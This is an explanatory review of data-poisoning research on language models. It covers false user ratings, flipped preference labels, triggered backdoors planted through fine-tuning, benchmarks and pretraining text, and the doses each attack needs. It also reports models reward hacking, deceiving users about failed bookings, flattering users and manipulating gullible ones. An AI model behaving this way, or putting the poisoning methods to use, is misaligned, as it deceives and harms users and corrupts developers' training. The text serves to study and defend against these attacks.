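If a developer trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, anyone with an account can add to the reward signal. Users choose the whole conversation before the answer they rate, and developers do not screen them the way OpenAI screened its contractors for InstructGPT. However, an ordinary user cannot write the answers that the chatbot trains on, or see or change anyone else's ratings.

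### Where a click goes

As of 2026, several large developers reserve the right to train on ratings. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users opt out of training, but if they click either thumb, it may still train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic stores a rated conversation for up to five years and may train on it after removing the link to the user's ID, according to its *Is my data used for model training?* Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' chats by default, but its *Is my data used for training* states an exception for chats that customers rate.

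Trained teams review feedback on Google's Gemini apps, and the company uses that feedback to develop machine-learning technologies. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. In AI Studio, a tool for developers, Google sometimes asks users to choose between two answers shown side by side. It records the vote along with both answers, according to Google's *Feedback*, so each vote produces a preference pair. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced in March that, from 24 April, the company would train on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. GitHub lists thumbs ratings among that data.

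The companies do not disclose on these pages how heavily a rating counts in training or how many ratings they discard. Disconnecting ratings from accounts protects privacy but may make it harder to notice when one person has submitted several hundred.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turns users' responses to its model, Composer, into rewards. Each training cycle draws on billions of tokens of real use. Cursor then runs its own tests on the new version and can release one as often as every five hours. In a comparison run on real users, the model's edits survived in their code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

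Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. This reward hacking involved no attacker, but it shows how closely a production model can come to follow the details of its feedback. One person's influence on such a system would be harder to detect and probably much smaller, since Jackson and colleagues describe the signal as noisy and say that progress requires large batches.

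### The flattering version of ChatGPT

In April 2025, user ratings helped change a chatbot that about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI revised the system prompt on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

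OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, and the update had added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI explained that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

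OpenAI had tested many of its adjustments separately, and each had looked beneficial. Such changes can still do harm in combination. Suppose a candid answer scores one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces its lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves the candid answer 0.6 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2, so the optimizer starts to favour flattery.

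OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. This was a weak check because one of the measures in such trials is the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback the training was meant to improve. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company trusted the users' reactions more than the testers' impressions.

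The episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, since the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a study from the following month, comes closer. It reports a trial in which each of three versions of a deployed model answered at least a million prompts. The versions differed in how much weight training had put on a reward model that predicted whether users would leave a "Love" reaction. These reactions were 9.7 per cent more frequent with a moderate weight, and 28 per cent more frequent with a heavy weight, than with none. The heavily weighted version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to react warmly to a goodbye.

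In both cases, a huge number of people who shared a preference gave the feedback. A single attacker cannot give that much feedback, so they would have to change something that other users' ratings barely affect.

### Why an answer must be possible but not certain

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, posted in July 2025 and revised in 2026) studies such an attacker. The model writes every answer, so a rating teaches it something only if the unwanted answer is possible but not certain.

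The loss function for KTO, the main training method in the study, helps to explain this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,f)}\Big[1-\sigma\big(f\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y)-z_0(x)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad r_\theta(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The rating $f$ is $+1$ for a thumbs-up and $-1$ for a thumbs-down. $r_\theta$ measures how much more probable the answer is under the trained model than under the reference model, and the baseline $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the two models on that prompt. The models are identical at the start of training, so $r_\theta$ and $z_0$ are both zero and every rating pushes its answer's log-probability with the same strength, up for a thumbs-up and down for a thumbs-down.

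How far that push moves the model depends on the answer's current probability. Suppose the model gives the unwanted answer to some prompt with probability $p$ and a single alternative otherwise, and write $p=\sigma(u)$, where $u$ is the log-odds that training adjusts. Then

$$\frac{d\log p}{du}=1-p$$

If $p$ is close to one, the slope is close to zero, and a thumbs-up has almost no effect because the answer can hardly become more probable. If $p$ is close to zero, the slope is large, but the user almost never sees the answer and so has nothing to rate. Over $n$ attempts the answer appears about $np$ times, so the total push is proportional to

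$$n\,p\,(1-p)$$

Thumbs-down clicks on the alternative add an equal amount. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 250 times smaller at $p=0.001$.

The attacker's prompts in the study often produced the unwanted answer, but not always. Among models of about 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 gave that answer 47 per cent of the time and Zephyr 68 per cent. GPT-5, a much stronger model, gave it 43 per cent of the time, nearly as often as Qwen 2.5, but the researchers did not go on to train GPT-5.

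All of this happens on the attacker's own prompts. The attack succeeds only if the change carries over to other people's prompts, which is much less certain.

### What the false ratings changed

The researchers used a program to create the attacker's rating logs and mixed them with ordinary examples from a public feedback dataset. In the standard run, 200 of 2,000 examples were false. They trained Zephyr on the mixture and tested it without the attacker's prompts, using both open questions and choices between a true and a false statement. GPT-4o judged the answers to the open questions.

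| Test | False examples in training | Method | Model chose or wrote the unwanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact, multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | KTO | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts (5% before) |
| False financial news, multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | KTO | 80.7% (34% before) |
| False financial news, multiple choice | 1 for every 100 honest examples | KTO | 73% |
| Insecure code, multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | KTO | 53% |
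| Insecure code, open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | KTO | 60% |
| Invented facts and false news, open-ended | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | KTO | Model went back to its original answers |
| Open-ended answers at high volume | 5,000 of 10,000 | KTO | 16% |
| Invented fact, multiple choice | 200 of 2,000 | DPO | 11% |
| Invented fact, open-ended | 200 of 2,000 | DPO | 5% |

Scores on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only the model's overall ability would not have noticed the attack.

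In the multiple-choice tests, a model that picked between the two statements at random would choose the false one half the time. The increase from 5 to 51 per cent therefore means that the model went from almost always rejecting an invented fact to choosing it about as often as the true statement, and 65 per cent is a mild preference for the false statement. The result for financial news is clearly above chance, but the untouched model already chose the false headline 34 per cent of the time.

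The attack mostly failed on open questions, which are closer to normal use. When the model was asked about the invented facts or the news, the false ratings didn't affect its answers in any combination the researchers tried with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40 per cent of them were false. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them false, the unwanted content appeared in 16 per cent of answers, but an ordinary user is unlikely to supply half of all feedback. The researchers expect that more false ratings would raise the figure, but the data don't show where it would level off.

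In a comparison run, the researchers gave themselves privileged access and attached the false answers directly to plain questions, again in a tenth of the examples. The model then chose the invented fact in 97 per cent of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 93 per cent of open-ended answers. KTO can evidently teach a model something false, but the false facts mostly failed to transfer from the attacker's artificial prompts to ordinary questions. For the open-ended tests, the researchers cut the learning rate to a fifth and made three passes through the data instead of one, to keep the model from collapsing. This gentler training may explain part of the gap between the two kinds of test.

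Insecure code was the exception. With 200 false examples, 60 per cent of the model's open-ended solutions skipped a standard security check. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows than to replace its knowledge with something new. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which scores mainly amplified existing behaviour, and makes habits a more plausible target than facts. Code that skips the check runs normally, so a programmer who copied it might see nothing wrong.

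At OpenAI, a reward meant for one context has since affected others. A signal used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality happened to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training spread the tendency to other modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and showed the same tendency. The signal came from the developer rather than from user ratings, and it operated at a scale no single user could match.

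### Dilution and the choice of optimizer

Honest feedback weakened the attack less than one might expect. With 10,000 honest examples and 100 false ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 per cent of the time. The researchers conclude that the number of false examples matters more than their share. They suggest that the honest ratings fail to cancel the false ones because most of them push the model in unrelated directions, while the false ones all push it toward the same answer.

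That explanation also limits how far the result applies. The honest examples came from a general-purpose dataset, so the test shows that ratings on other subjects offer little protection, but not what would happen if many honest users had rated answers about the same stock index. Honest ratings would also dilute the false ones far more on a popular chatbot. If a company trained on ten million ratings, 100 false ones would be one in 100,000, a thousandth of their share in the experiment. The 73 per cent figure also comes from a multiple-choice test, the kind on which the attack did best.

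Under DPO, the same attack had little effect. The model chose the invented fact in 11 per cent of multiple-choice tests, compared with 51 or 65 per cent under KTO, and mentioned it in 5 per cent of open-ended answers. (The paper does not make fully clear whether the 11 per cent is a rate or an increase over the untrained model.) The researchers call the effects under DPO and KTO comparable and conclude that the weakness does not depend on the loss function, but the multiple-choice results are too far apart to be called comparable. A fairer reading is that the attack has some effect under DPO, but the choice of method changes the size of that effect several times over.

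Nobody has tested the attack on a production pipeline. Zephyr was an old, small model when the study appeared, and the researchers trained it directly on the ratings. OpenAI said that thumbs ratings were one of several reward signals in the GPT-4o update, and the trial with "Love" reactions passed those reactions through a reward model first. Either arrangement could weaken or spread the effect of a small group of false ratings in ways the experiment could not measure. The researchers told major developers about the weakness and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards the study could not examine.

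### Learning which users to manipulate

Users can give false ratings without intending harm. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when some users sincerely reward answers that are bad for them. They trained four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters in simulated conversations, where another language model played the user and rated each conversation on a ten-point scale. The top sixteenth of conversations received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down, and both groups became training data for KTO. The conversations began from about 130,000 starting points and covered therapy, ticket booking, advice about risky behaviour, and politics.

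Harmful behaviour became much more common in all four settings. The therapy chatbot encouraged users to take heroin. The booking assistant claimed that it had reserved the tickets, although its booking tool always failed. In political conversations, the models learned to guess the user's opinion and agree with it.

The researchers then made only some of the simulated users gullible and included hints in the conversation about which ones were. Even when just 2 per cent were gullible, the models learned to treat them harmfully while behaving normally with almost everyone else. Gullible users fared about as badly when they were rare as when they were common. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor triggered by the user's apparent character, though nobody planted this one. It emerged in training because the same answer earned different ratings from different users.

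Standard tests would probably miss such behaviour. The models' scores on tests of sycophancy and toxicity changed little in most settings, and in one setting measured sycophancy fell while the harmful behaviour increased. Adding harmlessness data rarely reduced the harmful behaviour much, even when it made up most of the training data, though it improved the scores on those tests.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini filter out harmful conversations before training. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of them, but the model being trained still learned to be harmful. It seems to have extrapolated from the remaining conversations, in which slightly worse advice had earned slightly better ratings. By the end, the filter was rejecting nearly all of that model's conversations. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about reservations, but the model learned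 to talk users out of wanting to book instead.

These results depend on how realistic the simulated users were. A language model told to imagine a gullible person may reward manipulation more consistently than real people do. Williams and colleagues reply that only a small fraction of real users need to behave this way, and they list malicious raters among those who might. An attacker would still have limited reach if the model learned to misbehave only with people who resemble the attacker.

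### Has anyone done it?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of someone maliciously steering a chatbot through its ratings. However, some users in public chat logs do reward bad behaviour. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a user who praised a model's answers after jailbreaking it. That user wrote the praise in the conversation rather than clicking a rating, and may not have intended to influence later training.

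Attackers have already used false feedback against older kinds of systems. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as spam or as safe. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports that between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to mislead the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". It also describes 4chan users leaving thousands of one-star reviews to lower the ranking of CNN's app, and advises designers to assume that "any feedback mechanism will be weaponized".

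Spammers had stronger reasons to give false feedback than most chatbot users have. A spam filter only has to sort spam from other mail, and a spammer can see at once whether a message gets through and profits if it does. Someone who rates a chatbot's answers falsely may wait months for a new model and then find that nothing has changed.

The lack of known cases is nevertheless weak evidence that none has occurred. The GPT-4o update changed how the model responded to users everywhere, yet it passed OpenAI's tests and was released. If false ratings made a model slightly more likely to recommend one product or omit one security check, few users would notice, and the developer might mistake the change for an ordinary training error.

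## How many false labels does it take, and does honest data dilute them?

The user-rating experiment succeeded with one false example for every hundred honest ones, and its researchers concluded that the number of false examples matters more than their share. Rando and Tramèr instead gave their PPO threshold as a share, 5 per cent of the preference pairs. If a large developer had a million comparisons, an attacker who needed 5 per cent would have to corrupt 50,000 of them, and collecting more honest data would raise that number. But if success depended only on the number of false pairs, the attacker could corrupt about 2,100, as Rando and Tramèr did. That is 0.2 per cent of the dataset, and adding honest data would not make the attack harder.

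Most experiments can't show whether honest data dilutes false labels, because they use a single dataset of fixed size, where doubling the poisoning rate also doubles the number of corrupted examples. The evidence therefore comes mainly from theory and from a few experiments that varied the amount of honest data.

### Why the number might grow with the dataset

The main theoretical case for a fixed share is in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025). In their setting, an attacker adds pairs to an honest dataset to make the model adopt a target policy. The attacker knows everything about the training and can produce answers with any features the attack requires. Rewards are linear in a fixed list of features, and policies are log-linear.

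Honest pairs pull the reward model's weights away from the attacker's target, and injected pairs have to pull them back. If the target reward function scores the two answers in an injected pair $x$ points apart, the pair pulls toward the target with strength $x/(1+e^x)$. A pair with a small gap carries little information about the target. With a large gap, a reward model near the target is already almost certain of the label and learns little from it. The pull is therefore never more than about 0.278, which it reaches at a gap of 1.28 points. The opposing pull can grow with the number of honest pairs, $\bar n$. For single-turn conversations, Nika and colleagues prove that the smallest successful attack on a reward model and the policy trained from it needs at most

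$$\hat n_{\mathrm{RLHF}} \;\le\; \left\lceil \frac{\lambda\,\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2\,\bar n\,\|\omega^\dagger\|}{0.278} \right\rceil$$

injected pairs. Here $\omega^\dagger$ holds the weights of a reward function that produces the target policy, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If $\omega^\dagger$ has length one, it can separate two answers by at most two points, the gap used in earlier examples. The formula then allows about seven injected pairs for every honest one, far more than any experiment has needed.

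This is a ceiling, so it shows that a number of pairs proportional to the dataset is enough, without showing that the attacker needs that many. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* summarises the result as a requirement that grows linearly with the dataset, which is stronger than the theorems. Nika and colleagues do prove a minimum for DPO:

$$\hat n_{\mathrm{DPO}} \;\ge\; 2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{2(0.278)}\Big(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\|-\sqrt{\epsilon'}\Big)^2\right\rceil - \bar n$$

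The term in brackets is the distance between the parameters of the target and reference policies, less an allowance for error. The honest pairs enter with a minus sign, so the minimum number of injected pairs falls as the honest dataset grows. In effect, the bound allows for the possibility that honest pairs help the attacker. With 42,537 honest pairs, the size of the harmlessness dataset in several experiments, $\lambda$ times the squared term would have to exceed about 11,800 before the formula required one injected pair.

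The same limitation affects Nika and colleagues' comparison of the two training methods. They divide the DPO minimum by the reward-model ceiling to get a ratio that rises as the target moves away from the reference policy, and infer that DPO then stays closer to its reference under attack. With a large dataset, the ratio is negative and uninformative. Their version of DPO also includes a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, on moving the parameters away from the reference. The standard DPO loss has no such penalty, and without it the minimum disappears.

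However, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) concluded from experiments that DPO is easier to poison than PPO. Their paper, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, is the published version of their 2024 study.

### Limits on what flips can achieve

An attacker who can only flip labels is limited to the pairs already in the dataset. In log-linear DPO, each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, and by the lower bound given earlier, the attacker needs at least $(\|g^\dagger\|_2-\varepsilon)/(2\beta)$ flips. Here $g^\dagger$ is the sum of the honest pairs' gradients at the attacker's target, so its norm measures how strongly those pairs together pull training away from that target.

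Under this formula, an attack may require either a fixed share of the dataset or a fixed number of flips. If each new batch of honest pairs counts as strongly against the target as the last, doubling the dataset doubles $g^\dagger$, and the minimum number of flips rises in proportion, so the required share stays the same. But if the target differs from the honest policy only on prompts with a trigger, and the trigger has features that no honest pair contains, additional honest pairs add nothing to $g^\dagger$, so the required number stays the same.

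*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* also gives certificates, conditions under which no attack with $K$ flips can succeed, however cleverly the attacker chooses them. One of them is

$$\big(\|g^\dagger\|_2-\varepsilon\big)^2 \;>\; B^2\big(K+\mu K(K-1)\big)$$

where $B$ is the length of the largest shift that any flip produces. The number $\mu$ measures how closely the two most similar shifts line up, from 0 if they are perpendicular to 1 if they lie along the same line. Flips that push in different directions partly waste their effect, so a low $\mu$ makes the attack harder.

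Suppose $B$ is 0.2, $\mu$ is 0.1, $g^\dagger$ has length 7 and the attacker accepts no error. The simple minimum is 35 flips, but the certificate rules out every attack with 106 or fewer. If $\mu$ were 1, it would rule out only attacks with fewer than 35. A large preference dataset probably contains some near-duplicate pairs, which push $\mu$ towards 1, so the stronger guarantee may seldom be available. The test covers only one target policy, and an attack may be impossible even if the test fails.

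Kusaka and colleagues approached the minimum from another direction. They took an existing plan for flipping labels and worked out the cheapest plan that would produce the same reward model. Let $v$ list how much the original plan changes each pair's preference probability, and let $Pv$ be the part of that change which a reward model with fixed features can register. The minimum cost then satisfies

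$$\frac{\|Pv\|_2^2}{\|Pv\|_\infty} \;\le\; \text{minimum cost} \;\le\; \|v\|_1$$

The right-hand side is the number of flips in the original plan, and $\|Pv\|_\infty$ is the largest single entry of $Pv$. When a dataset has many more pairs than the reward model has features, many different sets of flips lead to the same reward model, and some are much smaller than others. A richer set of features leaves fewer such alternatives and can only increase the number of flips the attacker needs. The bounds treat labels as continuous probabilities.

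Kusaka and colleagues tested the idea on an attack that flipped 5 per cent of labels to make answers longer, using DPO on three models of up to 13 billion parameters. They cut none of the flips on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, 8 to 13 per cent on one of 73,907, and 20 to 30 per cent on one of 160,800. With fewer flips, answers on the largest dataset still grew longer, though less than under the original attack. The largest dataset had 2.2 times as many pairs as the middle one and used 1.7 to 1.9 times as many flips, which is closer to a fixed share than to a fixed number. But the attacks began at 5 per cent by design, so the comparison can't show that a much smaller attack would have failed.

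### A near-constant number of documents

The strongest evidence for a fixed number comes from training on text rather than preferences. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

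The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's. If the share had determined whether the attack worked, the largest model should have been much harder to poison.

Souly and colleagues found much the same in supervised fine-tuning. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. A formula they fitted implies that a hundredfold increase in the dataset raises the number needed by only about a sixth. The learning rate mattered more, since the number needed in the smallest dataset ranged from 20 to 90 across the learning rates they tried.

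These are narrow behaviours, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex ones need more examples. In another fine-tuning experiment, with Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. For each poisoned example, the researchers included one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. The clean data they increased a hundredfold was ordinary instructions. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data dilutes the poison very little, but it doesn't test how much a large amount of data about harmful requests would dilute it.

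In a further test, the researchers took GPT-3.5 models that had learned the language switch from 90 or 180 poisoned examples and trained them on German questions with English answers. About 100 such examples cut the success rate below 30 per cent. This correction came after the poisoning, so it is not a pure test of dilution, but 100 relevant examples evidently weakened the attack more than tens of thousands of irrelevant ones did.

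Later work on fine-tuning also found that success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, but the number required was different. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to train a hidden tool call into Qwen3-4B. No attempt with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The amount of benign data varied only fourfold, much less than in the earlier study.

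Clean data can even strengthen an attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs in which poisoned examples gave a model an unwanted persona. On Qwen3-8B, the persona appeared in 39 to 61 per cent of tests on average when 2 to 15 per cent of the data was poisoned, but in under 5 per cent when 60 per cent or more was poisoned. Clean data had this effect only when it was of the same kind as the poison. The persona almost never appeared when general instruction data was used instead. A defence that relies on adding honest data therefore needs to specify what kind.

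### Doses in preference training

Preference experiments usually report the share of data poisoned, not the number of examples. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly with DPO. In one attack, they rewrote the preferred answers in 3 per cent of pairs to mention a particular company, politician or political topic, and added a trigger to the prompts. Averaged over four such targets, the rate of mentions rose by 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable.

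Larger models were not reliably more resistant. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the average rise was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion, but the larger Llama 2 model was much more resistant than the smaller one. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that, in another setting, attack success rose with every increase in model size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

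Fu and colleagues then varied the dose from 0.01 to 5 per cent and fitted the frequency $f$ of the unwanted mention to the poisoning rate $r$:

$$\log f = a\,r + b$$

The slope $a$ ranged from 58 to 183 across three models and two names, with $r$ written as a fraction. Under the fitted formula, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the pairs would multiply a usually tiny frequency by 1.06 to 1.20, whereas each additional percentage point would multiply it by 1.8 to 6.2. This suggests that a minimal dose has little effect, although the researchers take the slopes as evidence that it can change a model substantially. The formula also can't hold at high doses, since three of the six fitted lines predict frequencies above 100 per cent when the poisoning rate reaches 5 per cent.

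The share of poisoned pairs often mattered less than the rest of the attack. With 3 per cent of pairs poisoned, Llama 3 8B's mentions of the same target rose by 5 to 97 points, depending on the trigger. A second attack added a trigger and reversed the labels in 5 per cent of pairs to degrade one quality at a time. It lowered the same model's helpfulness score by 48 points when aimed at helpfulness, and its honesty score by 7 when aimed at honesty.

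Pathmanathan and colleagues likewise found that poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data was enough to compromise DPO only when an informed attacker used a trigger. At 0.1 per cent, or about 43 pairs, even that attacker gained nothing, since choosing pairs with information or at random gave nearly equal harmfulness ratings. With random choice, DPO needed about the same poisoning rate as PPO in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. DPO's greater vulnerability in this comparison is therefore mainly to informed attackers. More passes through the data and a smaller $\beta$, both set by the developer, also made the poisoning more effective.

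Attacks without a trigger need a much larger share of false labels. Pathmanathan and colleagues' informed attacker needed 25 per cent, which they consider impractical in the real world. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) flipped labels at random for two reward models and found that the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved at 16 per cent in one and 33 per cent in the other. The formula for random errors given earlier puts the share of flips that would halve the raters' majority at 25 per cent, which is between those two results.

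### Which honest data dilutes the poison

The results fit together better if the comparison is between the false labels and the honest labels that bear on the same behaviour, ignoring the rest of the dataset. Suppose that a share $q$ of $n$ honest comparisons concerns that behaviour, and that a share $p$ of those favours the right answer. By the vote count used earlier, reversing the majority takes more than

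$$k_{\text{inject}} = (2p-1)\,q\,n \qquad\text{or}\qquad k_{\text{flip}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1)\,q\,n$$

false labels. A flip counts double because it removes an honest vote as well as adding a false one. With 100,000 comparisons, 1 per cent of them relevant and an 84-to-16 split among raters, the attacker needs about 680 injected pairs or 340 flips.

If the developer collects ten times as much data of the same mixture, both numbers rise tenfold, so the attacker needs a fixed share of the data. If all the new comparisons are about other subjects, $qn$ and both numbers stay the same. An unusual trigger makes $q$ practically zero, so the attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the behaviour at all. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, that number hardly depended on the size of the dataset. The calculation is rough, because a neural network also learns from prompts that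 merely resemble the relevant ones, but it explains why general-purpose feedback did so little to dilute the false ratings about a stock index.

The number of false labels an attacker needs also depends on whether the model already tends to produce the behaviour. A model can learn a new behaviour by imitating a poisoned document that contains it, whereas a flipped label only ranks an existing answer higher. This is probably why flipping the same 5 per cent of labels could fail or succeed under PPO in the experiments by Sanderson and colleagues, depending on the earlier fine-tuning.

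The share of false labels an attack seems to need also depends on how success is measured. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a DPO experiment in which 10 per cent of the pairs favoured answers hostile to AI. After training, a Qwen model preferred the attacker's answer in 99.6 per cent of the poisoned training pairs, up from 1.3 per cent, but the hostility carried over only partly to the answers it wrote for new prompts. DPO can widen the gap between two answers by making the rejected one less likely, without making the preferred one common. A dose that barely changes what users read may therefore appear to work when the test asks the model to choose between two given answers. Similarly, the user ratings worked in multiple-choice tests but mostly failed in open questions.

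None of the preference experiments held the number of false labels fixed while increasing the relevant honest labels a hundredfold, so the formula for $k$ is an explanation of existing results that nobody has tested directly. The table lists doses that researchers tried, and smaller ones might have worked in some rows. The rows are only loosely comparable because researchers measured success differently.

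| Study and training | What the attacker changed | Trigger | Dose | Result and how researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, PPO, 7B and 13B | Prompts and labels, random pairs | Yes | 5% (about 2,100 pairs) | Clearly more harmful free text |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO, Llama 2 7B | Prompts and labels, informed choice | Yes | 0.5% (about 212 pairs) | Harmfulness of free text rated 3.42 out of 5 |
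| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO, Llama 2 7B | Prompts and labels, random pairs | Yes | 4% (about 1,700 pairs) | Harmfulness of free text rated 3.43 out of 5 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO, Mistral 7B | Labels only | No | 25% with informed choice, 50% at random | Similar rise in harmful free text for both |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO, 1.7B | Prompts and labels | Yes | 2% | Compliance with all triggered harmful requests |
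| Fu and colleagues, DPO, up to 32B | Prompts and preferred answers | Yes | 3% | Unwanted mentions in free text up by 0.7 to 82 points, depending on the model |
| Kusaka and colleagues, DPO, up to 13B | Labels only, with the whole dataset known | No | 3.5% to 4.6% | Longer free text, a latent behaviour |
| *Aligning to Illusions*, reward models | Labels only, at random | No | 16% or 33%, depending on the model | Average score gap halved; no policy tested |
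| *LLM Hypnosis*, KTO, 7B | Prompts and ratings | No | 100 false examples with 10,000 honest ones | False headline chosen in 73% of multiple-choice tests, against 34% before |
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining, 600M to 13B | Whole documents | Yes | 250 documents (0.00016% to 0.0035% of the text) | Gibberish in free text, a new behaviour |
| Souly and colleagues, SFT, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Whole examples | Yes | 50 to 90 examples among 1,000 to 100,000 | Switch to German in over 80% of triggered answers |
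| *SilentCall*, SFT, 4B | Whole examples | Yes | About 1,000 examples; none worked below 750 | Hidden tool call in at least 90% of triggered tests |

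## How does it compare with poisoning other stages of training?

In that table, the attacks with the smallest doses used text that attackers wrote for a model to imitate. A dishonest annotator can only rank answers that already exist. But text that enters early must still have an effect after everything the developer does later, while preference data usually enters near the end of training, so its effects are corrected less. Which stage is most vulnerable therefore depends on the dose, what access the attacker needs, how far the effect spreads, whether later training removes it and what a reviewer would see.

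### Text from the open web

An attacker who targets pretraining needs no relationship with the developer, only a web page that ends up in the training corpus. However, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* points out that the attacker cannot ensure that anyone collects the page or that its content survives preprocessing.

Very little poisoned text can be enough. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents, although those taught models only to switch to gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes a more dangerous behaviour in Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers pretrained the models from scratch on a corpus containing 0.1 per cent attacker's text, then used entirely clean data to turn each one into an agent that works at a computer's command line. The largest agent still ran the attacker's command in about 92 per cent of tests with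 the trigger, and it behaved normally without it. Some effect remained when the poisoned share fell to 0.0005 per cent.

Pretraining text can in principle teach a model anything that text can demonstrate, including behaviour that annotators would never see in the model's answers. Reviewers can read the poisoned documents, but only if they can find them in the pretraining data.

### Example answers

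In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the attacker's answer, so it doesn't need to show the behaviour beforehand. Wan, Wallace and colleagues provided early evidence in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). According to Sanderson and colleagues, that attack reached near-perfect success with less than 1 per cent of the examples poisoned.

Sanderson and colleagues' own attack, on Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, succeeded on over 90 per cent of triggered requests with only the 90 corrupted refusal examples mentioned earlier. Without the trigger, the poisoned models complied with almost no harmful requests.

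An attacker at this stage must get whole examples into the developer's data, which seems harder than clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* examines one way around this difficulty, which is to offer data that does raise a benchmark score. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B on three tasks, with 2 to 10 per cent of the examples poisoned. In some runs the poisoned examples came in a training set, and in others they came in the benchmark's own test questions, which the developer then trained on. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations, and the backdoor worked on 82 to 100 per cent of new inputs with the trigger. On one task, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 were enough for a success rate of at least 99 per cent in the Qwen model.

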